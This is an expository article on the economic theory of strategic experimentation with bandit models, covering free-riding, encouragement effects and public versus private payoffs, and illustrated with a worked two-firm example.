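# Strategic experimentation in economics: learning from other players' payoffs or only from their actions

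## The bandit problem and what players can see of one another

Strategic experimentation is the part of economic theory that studies several people or firms who face the same uncertain option and can learn about it by trying it and by watching one another. Health authorities with a new drug, oil companies with an unexplored site and manufacturers with an unfamiliar machine are all in this position. Whoever tries the option bears the cost, while the knowledge may reach everybody. Economists study how much such a group experiments, how that compares with what would be best for the group, and how the answer changes with what the members can see of one another. Most of the theory assumes that they see everything, including results. A smaller literature assumes that they see only what the others do and have to guess the results.

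The formal tool is the two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler chooses repeatedly between two machines and knows how well one of them pays but not the other. Each pull of the unfamiliar machine yields both money and information, so a sensible gambler may accept a poor expected payout for a while. The economic models grew from *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974), which has a single decision-maker, and *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999), in which many players face the same problem and learn from one another's attempts.

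### Two firms and a new process

Suppose two firms make the same product by the same established method. A supplier offers both of them a new process, and nobody knows whether it suits the product. If it does, it will occasionally produce a very valuable batch. If it doesn't, it never will, and a firm that runs it wastes the running cost. Since the product is the same, the process suits either both firms or neither.

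Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, model this kind of situation with a safe arm (the established method) and a risky arm (the new process). The safe arm pays 0 because payoffs are measured relative to the established method. The risky arm costs c each time a player uses it. If it is good, each use pays m with probability λ and nothing otherwise. If it is bad, it never pays. Its quality is drawn at random once, before play begins, and both players start with the same belief p₀ that it is good. A good risky arm brings an expected gain of g = λm − c per use. The model requires g to be above 0, since otherwise nobody would gain from using the new process even if they knew it was good.

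In each period, player 1 chooses an arm and then player 2 chooses one. Both players discount payoffs by a factor δ between 0 and 1 per period. A player's payoff for the whole game is 1 − δ times the discounted sum of their per-period payoffs, so a player who earns g in every period has a payoff of g.

A player experiments by choosing the risky arm while still uncertain whether it is good. A payoff of m is called a success, or breakthrough. A bad arm cannot produce a success, so a single success proves the arm good, and a player who has had one should use the risky arm from then on.

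Other models relax this last feature. In Bolton and Harris's version, payoffs fluctuate continuously around an average that depends on the arm's quality, so good and bad news arrives gradually and no single observation is conclusive. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, kept the conclusive success but let time run continuously, with successes arriving at random moments. Most later work builds on their model. Renault and his co-authors went back to separate periods because, in continuous time, players who cannot see each other's payoffs could switch between the arms within an instant and so send a message without losing any payoff.

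In Example A, the running example, each use of the risky arm costs c = 1, a success pays m = 4, a good arm succeeds with probability λ = 0.5, the discount factor is δ = 0.8, and the prior belief is 0.34. So g = 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1.

### What a failure teaches

Suppose a player who gives the arm probability p of being good tries it and gets nothing. A good arm fails with probability 1 − λ and a bad arm fails for certain. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief:

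φ(p) = p(1 − λ) / [p(1 − λ) + 1 − p]

Odds are easier to work with than probabilities. The odds that the arm is good are p/(1 − p), and each failure multiplies them by 1 − λ. After n failures the odds are (1 − λ)ⁿ times their starting value, regardless of who had the failures or in what order, provided that everyone knows of them. The odds approach zero but never reach it, so no run of failures proves an arm bad.

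In Example A the prior odds are 0.34/0.66, about 0.515, and each failure halves them. One failure lowers the belief from 0.34 to about 0.205, and a second lowers it to about 0.114.

### Three cut-offs

How pessimistic should a player be before giving up? The answer depends on whose gains count and how far ahead the decision-maker looks.

A myopic player, who cares only about the current payoff, compares the expected receipts, pλm, with the cost c. These are equal when the belief p is at the myopic cut-off, c/(λm), or c/(c + g) because λm = c + g. The cut-off is 0.5 in Example A, so a myopic player with a belief of 0.34 would never start.

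A lone player who looks ahead will accept some loss now, because a success opens up a gain of g in every later period. Consider such a player at the point of giving up, when the choice is between stopping for good and trying exactly once more. The extra try brings an immediate payoff of pλm − c, which has weight 1 − δ in per-period units. With probability pλ it succeeds, and from the next period on the player earns g, which is worth δg today. The player is indifferent when

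(1 − δ)(pλm − c) + δpλg = 0

and solving for p gives the single-agent cut-off

p* = c(1 − δ) / [c(1 − δ) + g(1 − δ(1 − λ))].

A player deciding whether to keep trying needs to consider only one more try, not longer plans. Later tries in a plan take place only after the earlier ones have failed, when the player's belief is lower and a single try is worth less. So if one try is not worthwhile at today's belief, the last try in a longer plan is not worthwhile either. The same argument then rules out the try before it, and so on back to the first.

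In Example A, p* = 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. At the prior of 0.34, a try has an expected loss of 0.064 in per-period units (0.2 times an expected loss of 0.32) and an expected future gain of 0.136, so a lone player tries. After a failure, the loss would be 0.118 and the gain 0.082, so the player stops after one experiment.

Now let a planner choose for both players, see every outcome, and aim at the largest joint payoff. Put the moves on a single line, player 1, player 2, player 1 and so on, each half a period after the one before. If √δ is the discount factor for half a period, two halves make up δ, and the planner's problem becomes that of a lone player who moves every half-period. The planner's cut-off p** is thus the formula for p* with √δ in place of δ:

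p** = c(1 − √δ) / [c(1 − √δ) + g(1 − √δ(1 − λ))].

The objective behind this formula weights player 2's payoffs by √δ relative to player 1's, because player 2 always moves half a period later. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, states this weighting explicitly.

In Example A, √0.8 is about 0.894 and p** is 0.106/(0.106 + 0.553), or about 0.16. If the first experiment fails, the planner wants a second but not a third.

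| Failures so far | Odds that the arm is good | Belief | Lone player (p* = 0.25) | Planner (p** ≈ 0.16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.515 | 0.34 | experiments | experiments |
| 1 | 0.258 | 0.205 | stops | experiments |
| 2 | 0.129 | 0.114 | has stopped | stops |

The planner keeps experimenting longer because a success benefits both players. At a belief of 0.205, another experiment costs the player who makes it 0.118, as before, and brings each player an expected 0.082. The total of 0.164 exceeds the cost, so the pair should go ahead even though neither player would do so alone. Free-riding, which means experimenting less because others' experiments supply the information, arises because one player bears the cost of an experiment that benefits both.

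The size of the gap depends on patience, which is easier to see when the cut-offs are written as odds. The myopic cut-off is c/g. For a lone player who looks ahead, it is c/g multiplied by (1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δλ). This fraction is close to 1 when the player hardly cares about the future and close to 0 when the player is very patient. The planner's fraction has √δ in place of δ, and since √δ is larger, the fraction is always smaller. With very patient players it is about half the lone player's. The number of extra experiments this implies depends on how much each failure lowers the odds. One failure halves them when λ = 0.5, but it takes six or seven failures to do so when λ = 0.1.

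In the continuous-time model, Keller and colleagues show that any number N of cooperating players should give up on an arm when the odds that it is good fall to the myopic odds multiplied by r/(r + Nλ), where r is the discount rate and λ is the rate at which a good arm produces successes. For patient players, doubling the size of the group roughly halves these cut-off odds.

In Example A, the planner has player 1 use the risky arm in period 1 and player 2 do the same, whatever player 1's result. Each expects 0.34 × 2 − 1 = −0.32 from that period, which contributes −0.064 to the payoff. The probability that at least one of the two experiments succeeds is 0.34 × 0.75 = 0.255. If one does, both players earn 1 in every period from the second on, which contributes 0.8 × 0.255 = 0.204. Each player's payoff is 0.14. A lone player with the same prior gets −0.064 + 0.8 × 0.17 = 0.072, about half as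 much.

Both policies sometimes abandon a good arm. A good arm fails on a single try with probability 0.5, so a lone player in Example A abandons half of all good arms and the planner abandons a quarter. Keller and colleagues point out that such mistakes already occur in Rothschild's one-player problem. It is rational to stop before being certain that the arm is bad, and the chance of stopping wrongly falls as the gain from a good arm rises.

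### What players can see

The planner sees every outcome, but real players often do not. A player may lack information about either the other player's results or the other player's actions.

With public payoffs, each player sees what the others do and what they get. Keller and colleagues have in mind health authorities in different jurisdictions that test the same new drug and share their results freely, so one authority's disappointing trial makes all of them more pessimistic. A single number, the common belief, then sums up all the players know about the arm.

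With private payoffs, each player sees the others' actions but not their payoffs. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016), a survey of the field, gives the example of consumers, who see what other people buy but not how much they enjoy it. Similarly, a firm may know which suppliers a rival uses without knowing whether the rival is satisfied. Within the same industry, payoffs can be visible in some cases and private in others. *On Games of Strategic Experimentation* (Rosenberg, Salomon and Vieille, 2010) considers two pharmaceutical firms working on related molecules. If a successful firm immediately files a specific patent, its rival sees the result. In other cases, the rival sees only whether the research continues.

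Actions still carry information about payoffs, but how much depends on the other player's plans. If both firms in Example A try the new process in period 1 and fail, both beliefs fall to 0.114 when payoffs are public. When payoffs are private, each firm knows only of its own failure and holds a belief of 0.205. Firm 2 then watches firm 1 move in period 2. If firm 1 continues only after a success, a second use of the risky arm proves the arm good and raises firm 2's belief to 1, while a switch to the safe arm reveals the failure and lowers it to 0.114. If firm 1 would continue in any case, a second use teaches firm 2 nothing and its belief stays at 0.205. If firm 1 would continue half the time after a failure, a second use raises firm 2's belief to about 0.28.

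So firm 2 cannot interpret what it sees without a view of firm 1's strategy, which may in turn depend on what firm 1 expects firm 2 to conclude. The firms no longer share one belief, and as Rosenberg and colleagues observe, a full description of what a player thinks has to include beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on without end. This is a large part of why the theory is much less developed here. Hörner and Skrzypacz described the problem as largely unsolved in 2016, and Renault and his co-authors said the same in 2026 while supplying some of the missing results.

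With hidden actions, players see outcomes, such as a breakthrough, but not what the others did to bring them about. Hörner and Skrzypacz's survey gives the everyday example of co-authors, who see their joint output but not the hours the other put in. In *Collaborating*, Bonatti and Hörner (2011) study a team like this working on a project that may or may not be feasible. The danger is that players misjudge how much the group has tried. Suppose that in Example A firm 2 would hear of any success by firm 1 but cannot see whether firm 1 runs the process, and firm 1 secretly skips its turn. Firm 2 expected a trial and heard of no success, so it lowers its belief from 0.34 to 0.205, although nobody has tried anything. If firm 2 then tries and fails, its belief falls to 0.114, while firm 1, which knows there has been only one trial, has a belief of 0.205.

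Many real settings lie between these cases, because news leaks slowly or the players can talk. The amounts at stake can be large. *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* fits a model to data on offshore exploration, in which firms choose between drilling now and waiting to learn from their competitors. In its simulations, removing free-riding incentives raises the industry's surplus by 52%, and a perfect flow of information raises it by 24%. These results depend on the model being right, but they suggest that firms' incentives to drill and what they can learn from one another both matter a good deal.

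### What counts as an equilibrium

A planner's solution is how players should behave for their common good. To predict what they do when each pursues their own payoff, economists look for an equilibrium. A strategy specifies an action for every situation the player could face. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Most work on bandits also requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible course of play. This condition, called subgame perfection, rules out empty threats.

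A Markov perfect equilibrium also requires that players respond to the past only insofar as it affects their future payoffs. With public payoffs, this means that actions depend only on the current belief (and, where players alternate, on whose turn it is), so two players at a belief of 0.205 behave the same way regardless of who ran the failed experiment. In *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, Maskin and Tirole (2001) defend the restriction because it reduces the number of equilibria and describes the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality, though it also prevents players from punishing someone who shirked earlier.

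Sequential equilibrium is meant for games in which players know different things, as they do when payoffs are private. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, require every decision to be part of an optimal plan for the rest of the game, given the player's beliefs about what has happened so far. The equilibrium must specify those beliefs even at points that the players' strategies would never reach. The beliefs must also be consistent with the strategies, which Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, summarize as being limits of the beliefs that Bayes' rule yields for strategies closer and closer to the equilibrium ones. In the two-firm case, this matters when a firm unexpectedly goes back to the old method although its equilibrium strategy was to run the new process. Its rival has to interpret the move, and that interpretation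 can determine whether the move was worthwhile.

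## Public payoffs: why players free-ride on each other's experiments

When payoffs are public, players don't have to guess what the others know, but they can still free-ride on each other's experiments. Keller and colleagues worked out how self-interested players behave in this situation. Their model, the exponential bandit, is named after the exponential distribution of the time a good arm takes to produce its first success.

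### Learning in continuous time

At every moment, each of N players divides one unit of effort between the safe arm and the risky arm. A health authority, for instance, decides what fraction of its patients will get the new drug. Payoffs are again relative to the safe arm. A player who puts all their effort into the risky arm pays c per unit of time. If the arm is good, successes arrive at random at rate λ, and the player earns an average of g per unit of time after costs. A player who puts in a share k bears k times the cost and has successes at k times the rate, and all players see every success.

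Let K be the sum of the players' shares, which Keller and colleagues call the intensity of experimentation. During a short time dt, a good arm produces no success with probability 1 − Kλdt, and a bad arm never produces one. By Bayes' rule, the common belief p then drifts down as long as no success arrives:

dp = −Kλp(1 − p)dt

In odds, this is a steady decline at rate Kλ. An amount X of experimentation without a success multiplies the odds by e^(−λX), much as n failures multiply them by (1 − λ)ⁿ when time runs in separate periods. If the group stops at a belief q, the amount of experimentation is therefore

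X = (1/λ) × ln(odds at the start ÷ odds at q).

The amount of experimentation depends only on the beliefs at which the group starts and stops. Two players experimenting full-time reach q in half the time one player needs, but they do the same total amount. So a group can fall short of the efficient outcome by stopping too early, experimenting too slowly, or both.

Cooperating players would all work full-time until the odds fall to the cut-off given earlier, (c/g) × r/(r + Nλ), and then all stop. For very patient players, the formula for X implies that a cooperating pair does about 0.69/λ more experimentation than a lone player, where 1/λ is the average time one full-time player needs to get a first success from a good arm.

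In a case close to Example A, c = 1 and g = 1 as before, and the discount rate r is half the success rate λ. The myopic cut-off is then 0.5, the lone player's is 0.25 and the cooperating pair's is about 0.167.

### When a player is willing to experiment

At belief p, a full unit of effort on the risky arm brings an expected loss of ℓ(p) = c − p(c + g) per unit of time. The loss is 0 at the myopic cut-off and grows as the belief falls. In return, the effort produces information. Its value to one player is

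b = λp[g − u − (1 − p)u′]/r,

where u is the player's payoff at belief p and u′ is the slope of that payoff. A success arrives at expected rate λp and raises the payoff from u to g. The term with u′ accounts for the fall in the payoff as the belief slides down without a success.

Every player gains b from each unit of effort, whoever supplies it, but only the supplier bears the loss ℓ(p). If the others' shares add up to K₋, a player who puts in a share k has a payoff of

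u = K₋b + k(b − ℓ(p)).

The player experiments with full effort if b is greater than ℓ(p) and not at all if it is smaller. If the two are equal, the player is indifferent and the second term disappears, leaving a payoff of u = K₋ℓ(p). The player should therefore experiment if u is above K₋ℓ(p) and use the safe arm if it is below. Each additional unit of effort by the others raises this threshold by ℓ(p), which is the basic form of free-riding.

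Suppose that two players both follow the lone player's policy and work full-time until the belief reaches 0.25. Just above 0.25, almost nothing is left to gain, so u is close to 0. The expected loss there is 0.5, and because the other player is working full-time, the bar is also 0.5. Both players therefore fail the test by a wide margin. Either could switch to the safe arm at once, let the other continue to 0.25, and get the same information slightly later without bearing the expected loss.

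The cooperative policy is not an equilibrium, for a similar reason. As the belief approaches the cooperative cut-off, a single player's benefit from an experiment falls to 1/N of its cost, so a selfish player stops well before that point. Keller and colleagues show that every Markov perfect equilibrium is inefficient.

### The symmetric equilibrium

Suppose that all N players behave in the same way. Just above the lone player's cut-off, they cannot all work full-time, because each would prefer to leave the work to the others. They cannot all stop either, because then each would face the lone player's problem and want to start. The remaining possibility is that they all divide their effort between the arms, which is optimal only if each is indifferent. Setting b equal to ℓ(p) gives the indifference condition

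λp[g − u − (1 − p)u′] = rℓ(p).

This equation determines where experimentation ends. At the lowest belief at which anyone experiments, the payoff u is 0, and the equation becomes λp(1 − p)u′ = λpg − rℓ(p). The right-hand side is a lone player's net gain from one last bit of effort, which is negative below the lone player's cut-off p*. If the players continued below p*, their payoffs would have to be negative at slightly higher beliefs, and they would do better with the safe arm. Nor can they stop above p*, since any player can ignore the others and do at least as well as a lone player. So experimentation stops at p*, and the indifference condition has exactly one solution that starts there:

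u(p) = (rc/λ) × [Ω*(1 − (1 − p)/(1 − p*)) − (1 − p) ln(Ω*/Ω)]

Here Ω = (1 − p)/p is the odds that the arm is bad, and Ω* is its value at p*. By the test above, the other N − 1 players must together put in u/ℓ(p), so each player's share is

k = u(p) / [(N − 1)ℓ(p)].

As the belief rises from p*, this share grows from 0 until it reaches 1, and above that point everyone works full-time. Keller and colleagues prove that this is the only symmetric Markov equilibrium. In the numerical case, total effort at different beliefs is as follows:

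| Belief | Lone player | Two players together | Ten players together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1 | 2 | 1.70 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 0.34 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 and below | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a belief of 0.34, two players together experiment less than a quarter as much as one player would alone, and ten players together experiment about half as much as two. In a cooperating group, all players would experiment full-time at every belief in the table except the lower part of the range in the lowest row, since a group of two would stop at 0.167 and a group of ten at about 0.045.

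The indifference condition does not contain N, so wherever players use both arms, their payoffs do not depend on the size of the group. At a belief of 0.34, a lone player gets 0.034, each player in the symmetric equilibrium gets 0.036, and two cooperating players would get 0.097 each. Players in the equilibrium gain almost nothing from having others in the group because they lose nearly all the benefit by waiting for one another to experiment.

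Effort also dwindles quickly near the end. At the cut-off, the payoff u starts from 0 with a slope of 0, so close to it effort is proportional to the square of the distance from the cut-off. The belief approaches 0.25 without reaching it, and the amount of experimentation approaches the lone player's amount, however many players there are. In Bolton and Harris's model, a player who persists beyond the lone player's cut-off can draw the others in later. With conclusive successes, only a success would draw them in, and by then the player who had it would have nothing left to learn.

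### Taking turns

Players do better in equilibria where each uses only one arm at a time. With two players, each experiments only if their payoff exceeds a threshold, which is ℓ(p) if the other player experiments and 0 if the other watches. When both payoffs lie between 0 and ℓ(p), one player therefore experiments in equilibrium while the other watches, and either player can take either role.

In the numerical case, the most unequal equilibrium of this type has both players working full-time until the belief falls to about 0.436. Player 1 then rests while player 2 works alone until the belief reaches 0.409. They then switch roles, and player 1 works alone until the belief reaches 0.25, where all experimentation ends. At a belief of 0.34, player 1 has a payoff of 0.034, exactly what a lone player would get, and player 2 has 0.109. Their average payoff there is about twice the payoff in the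 symmetric equilibrium, because one player working full-time experiments much faster than two players who each put in a ninth of their effort.

Keller and colleagues prove that no Markov perfect equilibrium has all players using cut-offs, as a lone player does. This rules out a simpler arrangement without the change of places at 0.409, in which player 2 drops out at some belief and player 1 carries on alone until 0.25. Working backwards from the end shows why. During the last stretch, player 1 bears the cost of experimenting while player 2 watches, so player 2 has the higher payoff. At 0.409, player 2's payoff reaches the bar of 0.18 while player 1's is only 0.09. At slightly higher beliefs, player 2 wants to experiment whatever player 1 does, and player 1, still below the bar, then prefers to watch. So player 1 must stop experimenting for a while and start again later, which is not a cut-off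 strategy.

Keller and colleagues gave a more intuitive account in a 2003 version of the paper. The total amount of experimentation is fixed, so the players can affect only how fast they get through it. The player who has to do the last stretch is in no hurry to reach it, while the other looks forward to it and is willing to experiment to reach it sooner.

Players can also swap between experimenting and free-riding more often, which brings their payoffs closer together and lets both experiment at the same time over a wider range of beliefs. The group then learns faster and earns more in total. Any equilibrium in which players use one arm at a time and switch finitely often has a higher average payoff than the symmetric equilibrium at all beliefs where players use both arms in the symmetric one. If the switches are frequent enough, both players do better than in the symmetric equilibrium,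 except at beliefs very close to the lone player's cut-off. The total amount of experimentation stays the same for any finite number of switches, because someone must be the last to experiment, and that player has no reason to go further than a lone player would.

Two players can both use cut-offs in equilibrium if they differ enough, though identical players cannot. In *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, Das, Klein and Schmid (2019) gave one player a lower success rate on a good arm, as when a small oil firm drills next to a multinational with better equipment. The weaker player contributes little, so the stronger one has little reason to wait for them. If the gap is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which the weaker player stops first and the stronger one continues alone to their single-agent cut-off. This equilibrium gives the highest total payoff of all the Markov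 perfect equilibria. In *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric safe options* (2024), Das, Klein and Schmid found a similar condition when the players differ in what the safe arm pays them. The player with the better safe option experiments less, which they offer as a reason why new technologies often come from start-ups.

### Turns that never run out

Players can experiment more in total than a lone player would if none of them is ever the last to experiment. Keller and colleagues construct equilibria in which the players take turns experimenting and switch infinitely often within a finite time. Each turn lowers the belief by less than the one before, and the final belief can lie anywhere between the cooperative cut-off and the lone player's. In the numerical case, two players could bring the final belief arbitrarily close to 0.167.

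A player in such an equilibrium accepts a small loss now because they will gain more from the other players' later turns. No threats are needed. If a player skips their turn, the belief does not fall and the next player's turn does not begin, so the player only delays their own benefit.

The group then does nearly the efficient amount of experimentation, but too slowly, because only one player experiments at a time during this phase. The construction also depends on turns that can become arbitrarily short, which is impossible for a firm that must commit to a whole production run or an authority that must enrol a whole group of patients.

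### The last experimenter when time runs in periods

If time runs in separate periods, a turn can't be shorter than one experiment, so the solution just described no longer works. In the part of *Strategic experimentation with private payoffs* that covers public payoffs, Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2015) show that experimentation stops at the lone player's cut-off, even if a mediator helps the players coordinate.

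In the 2012 working-paper version, Heidhues and colleagues count the experiments made by two players who choose simultaneously in each period. Suppose none succeeds, and let n* be the number that a lone player with the same prior would make. In every Nash equilibrium, the two players together make n* − 1, n* or n* + 1 experiments. Keller and colleagues considered only Markov strategies, but this theorem also covers strategies that reward or punish past behaviour. Renault and colleagues note that such strategies can overcome free-riding when time is continuous.

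The first step of the proof is that experimentation must end. Below the planner's cut-off, any further experiment makes the average of the two players' payoffs negative, so at least one player expects to lose. That player could get at least 0 by using the safe arm forever. So in equilibrium nobody experiments below the planner's cut-off, and a finite number of failures brings the belief below it.

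There must then be a last period in which somebody experiments. Suppose first that the players do not randomize. Whoever experiments in that period knows that nobody will try again after a failure, so, like a lone player, they experiment only if their own chance of success justifies the cost. The belief must therefore be at or above the lone player's cut-off, which means that at most n* − 1 experiments can have failed before. The total number of experiments is at most n* if one player experiments in the last period and at most n* + 1 if both do.

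Randomization complicates this, because a player may not know whether an experiment is the last. Suppose a player experiments with positive probability at a belief below the lone player's cut-off. The player's own chance of success does not cover the cost, so the experiment can be worthwhile only if somebody may experiment again after a failure, at a still lower belief. The same reasoning applies to that later experiment, and to each one after it, until the belief is below the planner's cut-off. Nobody experiments there, which is a contradiction.

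It remains to show that the players do not give up too early. When the belief is above the lone player's cut-off, either player can get a positive payoff by acting alone. If the chance of any experiment in the near future were tiny, both players' equilibrium payoffs would be tiny too, and acting alone would be better. So over any sufficiently long stretch of periods, the chance that somebody experiments is at least some fixed positive number, and over many such stretches the chance that nobody does shrinks to 0. The players may delay for a long time, but they will almost surely continue until the belief is no longer above the cut-off. The total can be n* − 1 only if the belief lands exactly on the cut-off, where a lone player is indifferent, and this happens only for exceptional priors.

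The total number of experiments can be n* + 1. Suppose the players in Example A moved simultaneously. A lone player makes one experiment, so n* = 1. If both experiment in period 1, each has a payoff of 0.14. A player who switches to the safe arm avoids the loss from experimenting but learns from one experiment instead of two, and gets 0.8 × 0.17 = 0.136. So it is an equilibrium for both to experiment, and the total is two, which is also what the planner wants. This match is largely a coincidence, because for a prior below one third, such as 0.32, at least one player would rather watch, although the planner would still want both to experiment.

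### One experiment instead of two

The extra experiment disappears when players alternate, as in the model of Renault and colleagues. Two players can both run the last experiment only if they choose at the same moment, without knowing each other's result. With alternating moves, only one player runs the last experiment, having seen every earlier result. That player's belief must be at or above the lone player's cut-off, so the total cannot exceed n*. If no sequence of failures takes the belief exactly to the cut-off, the total cannot be lower than n* either. Renault and colleagues conclude that the players run exactly n* experiments in every Nash equilibrium with a bad arm.

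In Example A, that means the players make one experiment, while the planner would make two. Renault and colleagues calculate a floor for the belief, (1 − δ)c/[(1 − δ)λm + δg], below which an experiment would not be worthwhile even if the player learned the arm's true quality for free straight afterwards. Here the floor is 0.167, so nobody makes a third experiment at a belief of 0.114. The belief before a second experiment is 0.205, which is above the floor, so that experiment could be worthwhile if others followed. But a failure would end all experimentation, and a lone player would not make a last experiment at that belief, so nobody makes the second one.

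The theorem determines how many experiments the players make but not who makes them. If player 1 experiments in period 1 and player 2 watches, player 1 has the lone player's payoff of 0.072. Player 2 sees the result and, if it is a success, uses the risky arm from then on. Player 2 avoids the loss from experimenting and gets 0.34 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.17.

Each player would therefore like the other to go first. If player 1 waits while player 2 experiments, player 1 learns the result in time for period 2 and gets 0.136, nearly twice the payoff from going first. So it is not an equilibrium here for both players to apply the lone player's policy to their common belief. Renault and colleagues show that this policy is not an equilibrium whenever the prior is above the lone player's cut-off, below the myopic cut-off, and low enough that one failure would end experimentation. In Example A, these conditions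 hold for priors between 0.25 and 0.40.

Three kinds of outcome are possible instead:

| Who experiments | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, and player 2 never would | 0.072 | 0.17 |
| Player 2, and player 1 never would | 0.136 | 0.072 |
| Whoever's turn it is, with probability 0.18 | 0.072 | 0.09 |
| Both, as the planner wants (not an equilibrium) | 0.14 | 0.14 |

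In the first row, player 1 gains nothing by skipping a turn, because player 2 would wait too and player 1 would face the same choice a period later. The same is true of the second row with the roles reversed. The third row is the only symmetric Markov equilibrium. The probability of 0.18 makes the player whose turn it is indifferent between going now and waiting in the hope that the other will go.

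Heidhues and colleagues call this kind of contest over the final experiment a war of attrition. It delays experiments but doesn't change their number, because one player eventually gives in. In the symmetric equilibrium, there is a 36% chance that nobody has tried the arm after five turns. The two payoffs add up to 0.162, compared with 0.242 when it is clear from the start that player 1 will experiment and 0.28 under the planner. Many intermediate outcomes are also equilibria. Player 1 can experiment in period 1 with any probability, provided that both players experiment with probability 0.18 afterwards, and player 2's payoff can then be anything from 0.072 to 0.17.

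The planner's arrangement would double player 1's payoff compared with the first row but lower player 2's from 0.17 to 0.14. A player who is confident that the other will go first has no incentive to agree to share the work.

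## Public payoffs: when the prospect of others' experiments encourages one's own

Experimentation stops at the lone player's cut-off in most of the equilibria above because a single success removes all doubt about the risky arm. In Bolton and Harris's model, results are less conclusive, and the group keeps experimenting when a lone player would have stopped. Each member has an added reason to experiment because good results may bring the others back to the risky arm.

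### The encouragement effect

In Bolton and Harris's model, a player's accumulated payoff from the risky arm is a Brownian motion with unknown drift, meaning steady growth at an unknown average rate plus random noise. The players' common belief p therefore moves up and down in tiny steps. Over a short time dt, the typical size of a step is

p(1 − p) × (a/σ) × √(K dt)

where a is the gap between the average payoffs of a good and a bad arm, σ is the strength of the noise and K is the players' total effort. Upward and downward steps balance on average. If σ equals a and one player works full-time, a belief of 0.3 typically moves by about 0.02 in a hundredth of a unit of time.

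Suppose the belief has just fallen below the lone player's cut-off and everyone else has stopped experimenting. A player who continues has a fair chance of raising the belief to the point where the others resume, and can then learn from their results without having to experiment. A lone player at the cut-off is indifferent between the arms, so even a small extra benefit is enough to make a member of a group continue.

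When players observe each other's payoffs, the prospect of others' later experiments leads a player to experiment more now, to bring forward the information from the experiments others run in response. Bolton and Harris call this the encouragement effect. It works against free-riding, in which a player experiments less today because others are experimenting today.

Bolton and Harris prove that their game has exactly one symmetric Markov equilibrium, and both effects appear in it. Their proof of encouragement covers only that equilibrium. According to Hörner and Skrzypacz, it was still unknown in 2016 whether the game with discounting has any asymmetric Markov equilibria.

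### Two conditions

Keller and colleagues identify two conditions for the encouragement effect. A player's extra experiment must make others more likely to experiment later, and those later experiments must still be valuable to that player.

Exponential bandits meet only the first condition. A success would bring everyone back to the risky arm, but the pioneer would then have nothing left to learn from them, so a pioneer stops where a lone player would. Equilibria in which players take turns infinitely often are an exception, because the next player experiments if a turn ends without a success, when the pioneer still has something to learn.

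### Successes that are only suggestive

In *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (Keller and Rady, 2010), successes arrive at rate λ₁ if the arm is good and at a lower but still positive rate λ₀ if it is bad. In research, a success might be one of several crucial proofs that a paper needs. Each success multiplies the odds that the arm is good by λ₁/λ₀, so it never makes the players certain. Between successes, the odds decline at rate K(λ₁ − λ₀).

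In the earlier numerical case, a good arm gains 1 per unit of time relative to the safe arm, a bad arm loses 1, and the discount rate r is half of λ₁, the success rate of a good arm. Now suppose λ₁ is 1 and a bad arm succeeds a quarter as often as a good one, so that each success multiplies the odds that the arm is good by four. The payoff from each success and the running cost adjust to keep the average gain and loss at 1. A lone player's cut-off is then about 0.322, compared with 0.25 when successes were conclusive.

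Keller and Rady prove that in every Markov perfect equilibrium of this model, symmetric or not, somebody experiments below the lone player's cut-off. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that everyone stops at that cut-off:

- A lone player there is indifferent, because the chance of a success just makes up for the expected loss.
- For the members of a group to be willing to stop at the same point, a success must be worth no more to them than to a lone player. It can't be worth less, because each can ignore the others, so it must be worth exactly the same.
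- After a success, however, the belief is high enough for a lone player to want to experiment, so every member of the group does. Each of them then gets free information from the rest and is better off than a lone player.

So a success can't be worth the same to a lone player as to a member of a group, and the group can't stop there. In the example, a success at a belief of 0.322 raises the belief to 0.655. At that belief a lone player's payoff is 0.36, while each of two players in the symmetric equilibrium gets 0.39. The difference is the value of having a second player check whether the success was a fluke. When successes are conclusive, the payoff after a success is g in both cases, so there is no contradiction.

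The symmetric equilibrium has the same shape as with conclusive successes, but its stopping point now lies between the lone player's cut-off and the cooperative one:

| Number of players | Stopping belief in the symmetric equilibrium | Stopping belief if they cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| 2 | 0.316 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.308 | 0.094 |

Encouragement has only a small effect in this example. Starting from a belief of 0.5 and seeing no success, a lone player does 0.99 units of experimentation, where a unit is one player working full-time for one unit of time. Two players together approach 1.03 units in equilibrium, while a cooperating pair would do 1.46. Keller and Rady show that both free-riding and encouragement get stronger as the group grows. In this example, the cooperative cut-off falls much faster than the equilibrium one, so equilibrium experimentation falls further short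 of the cooperative amount in larger groups.

The encouragement effect also makes taking turns more attractive. With conclusive successes and finitely many turns, the last experimenter bears the whole cost of the final stretch and is worse off during it than in the symmetric equilibrium. With suggestive successes, Keller and Rady construct equilibria with finitely many turns in which every player, including the last experimenter, does better than in the symmetric equilibrium.

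Players can also reward the last experimenter with a larger share of the benefits after a success. This keeps experimentation going at lower beliefs, but at higher beliefs one of the two players drops out sooner. Average payoffs rise for pessimistic groups and fall for optimistic ones, which led Keller and Rady to conjecture that no single Markov equilibrium is best at every belief.

### Bad news: machines that break down

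In the models so far, a notable event is good news, and players grow discouraged when nothing happens. With new equipment, the reverse is often true. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) gives the example of aircraft manufacturers that wanted to replace nickel–cadmium batteries with lighter lithium-ion ones. After lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium for its A350.

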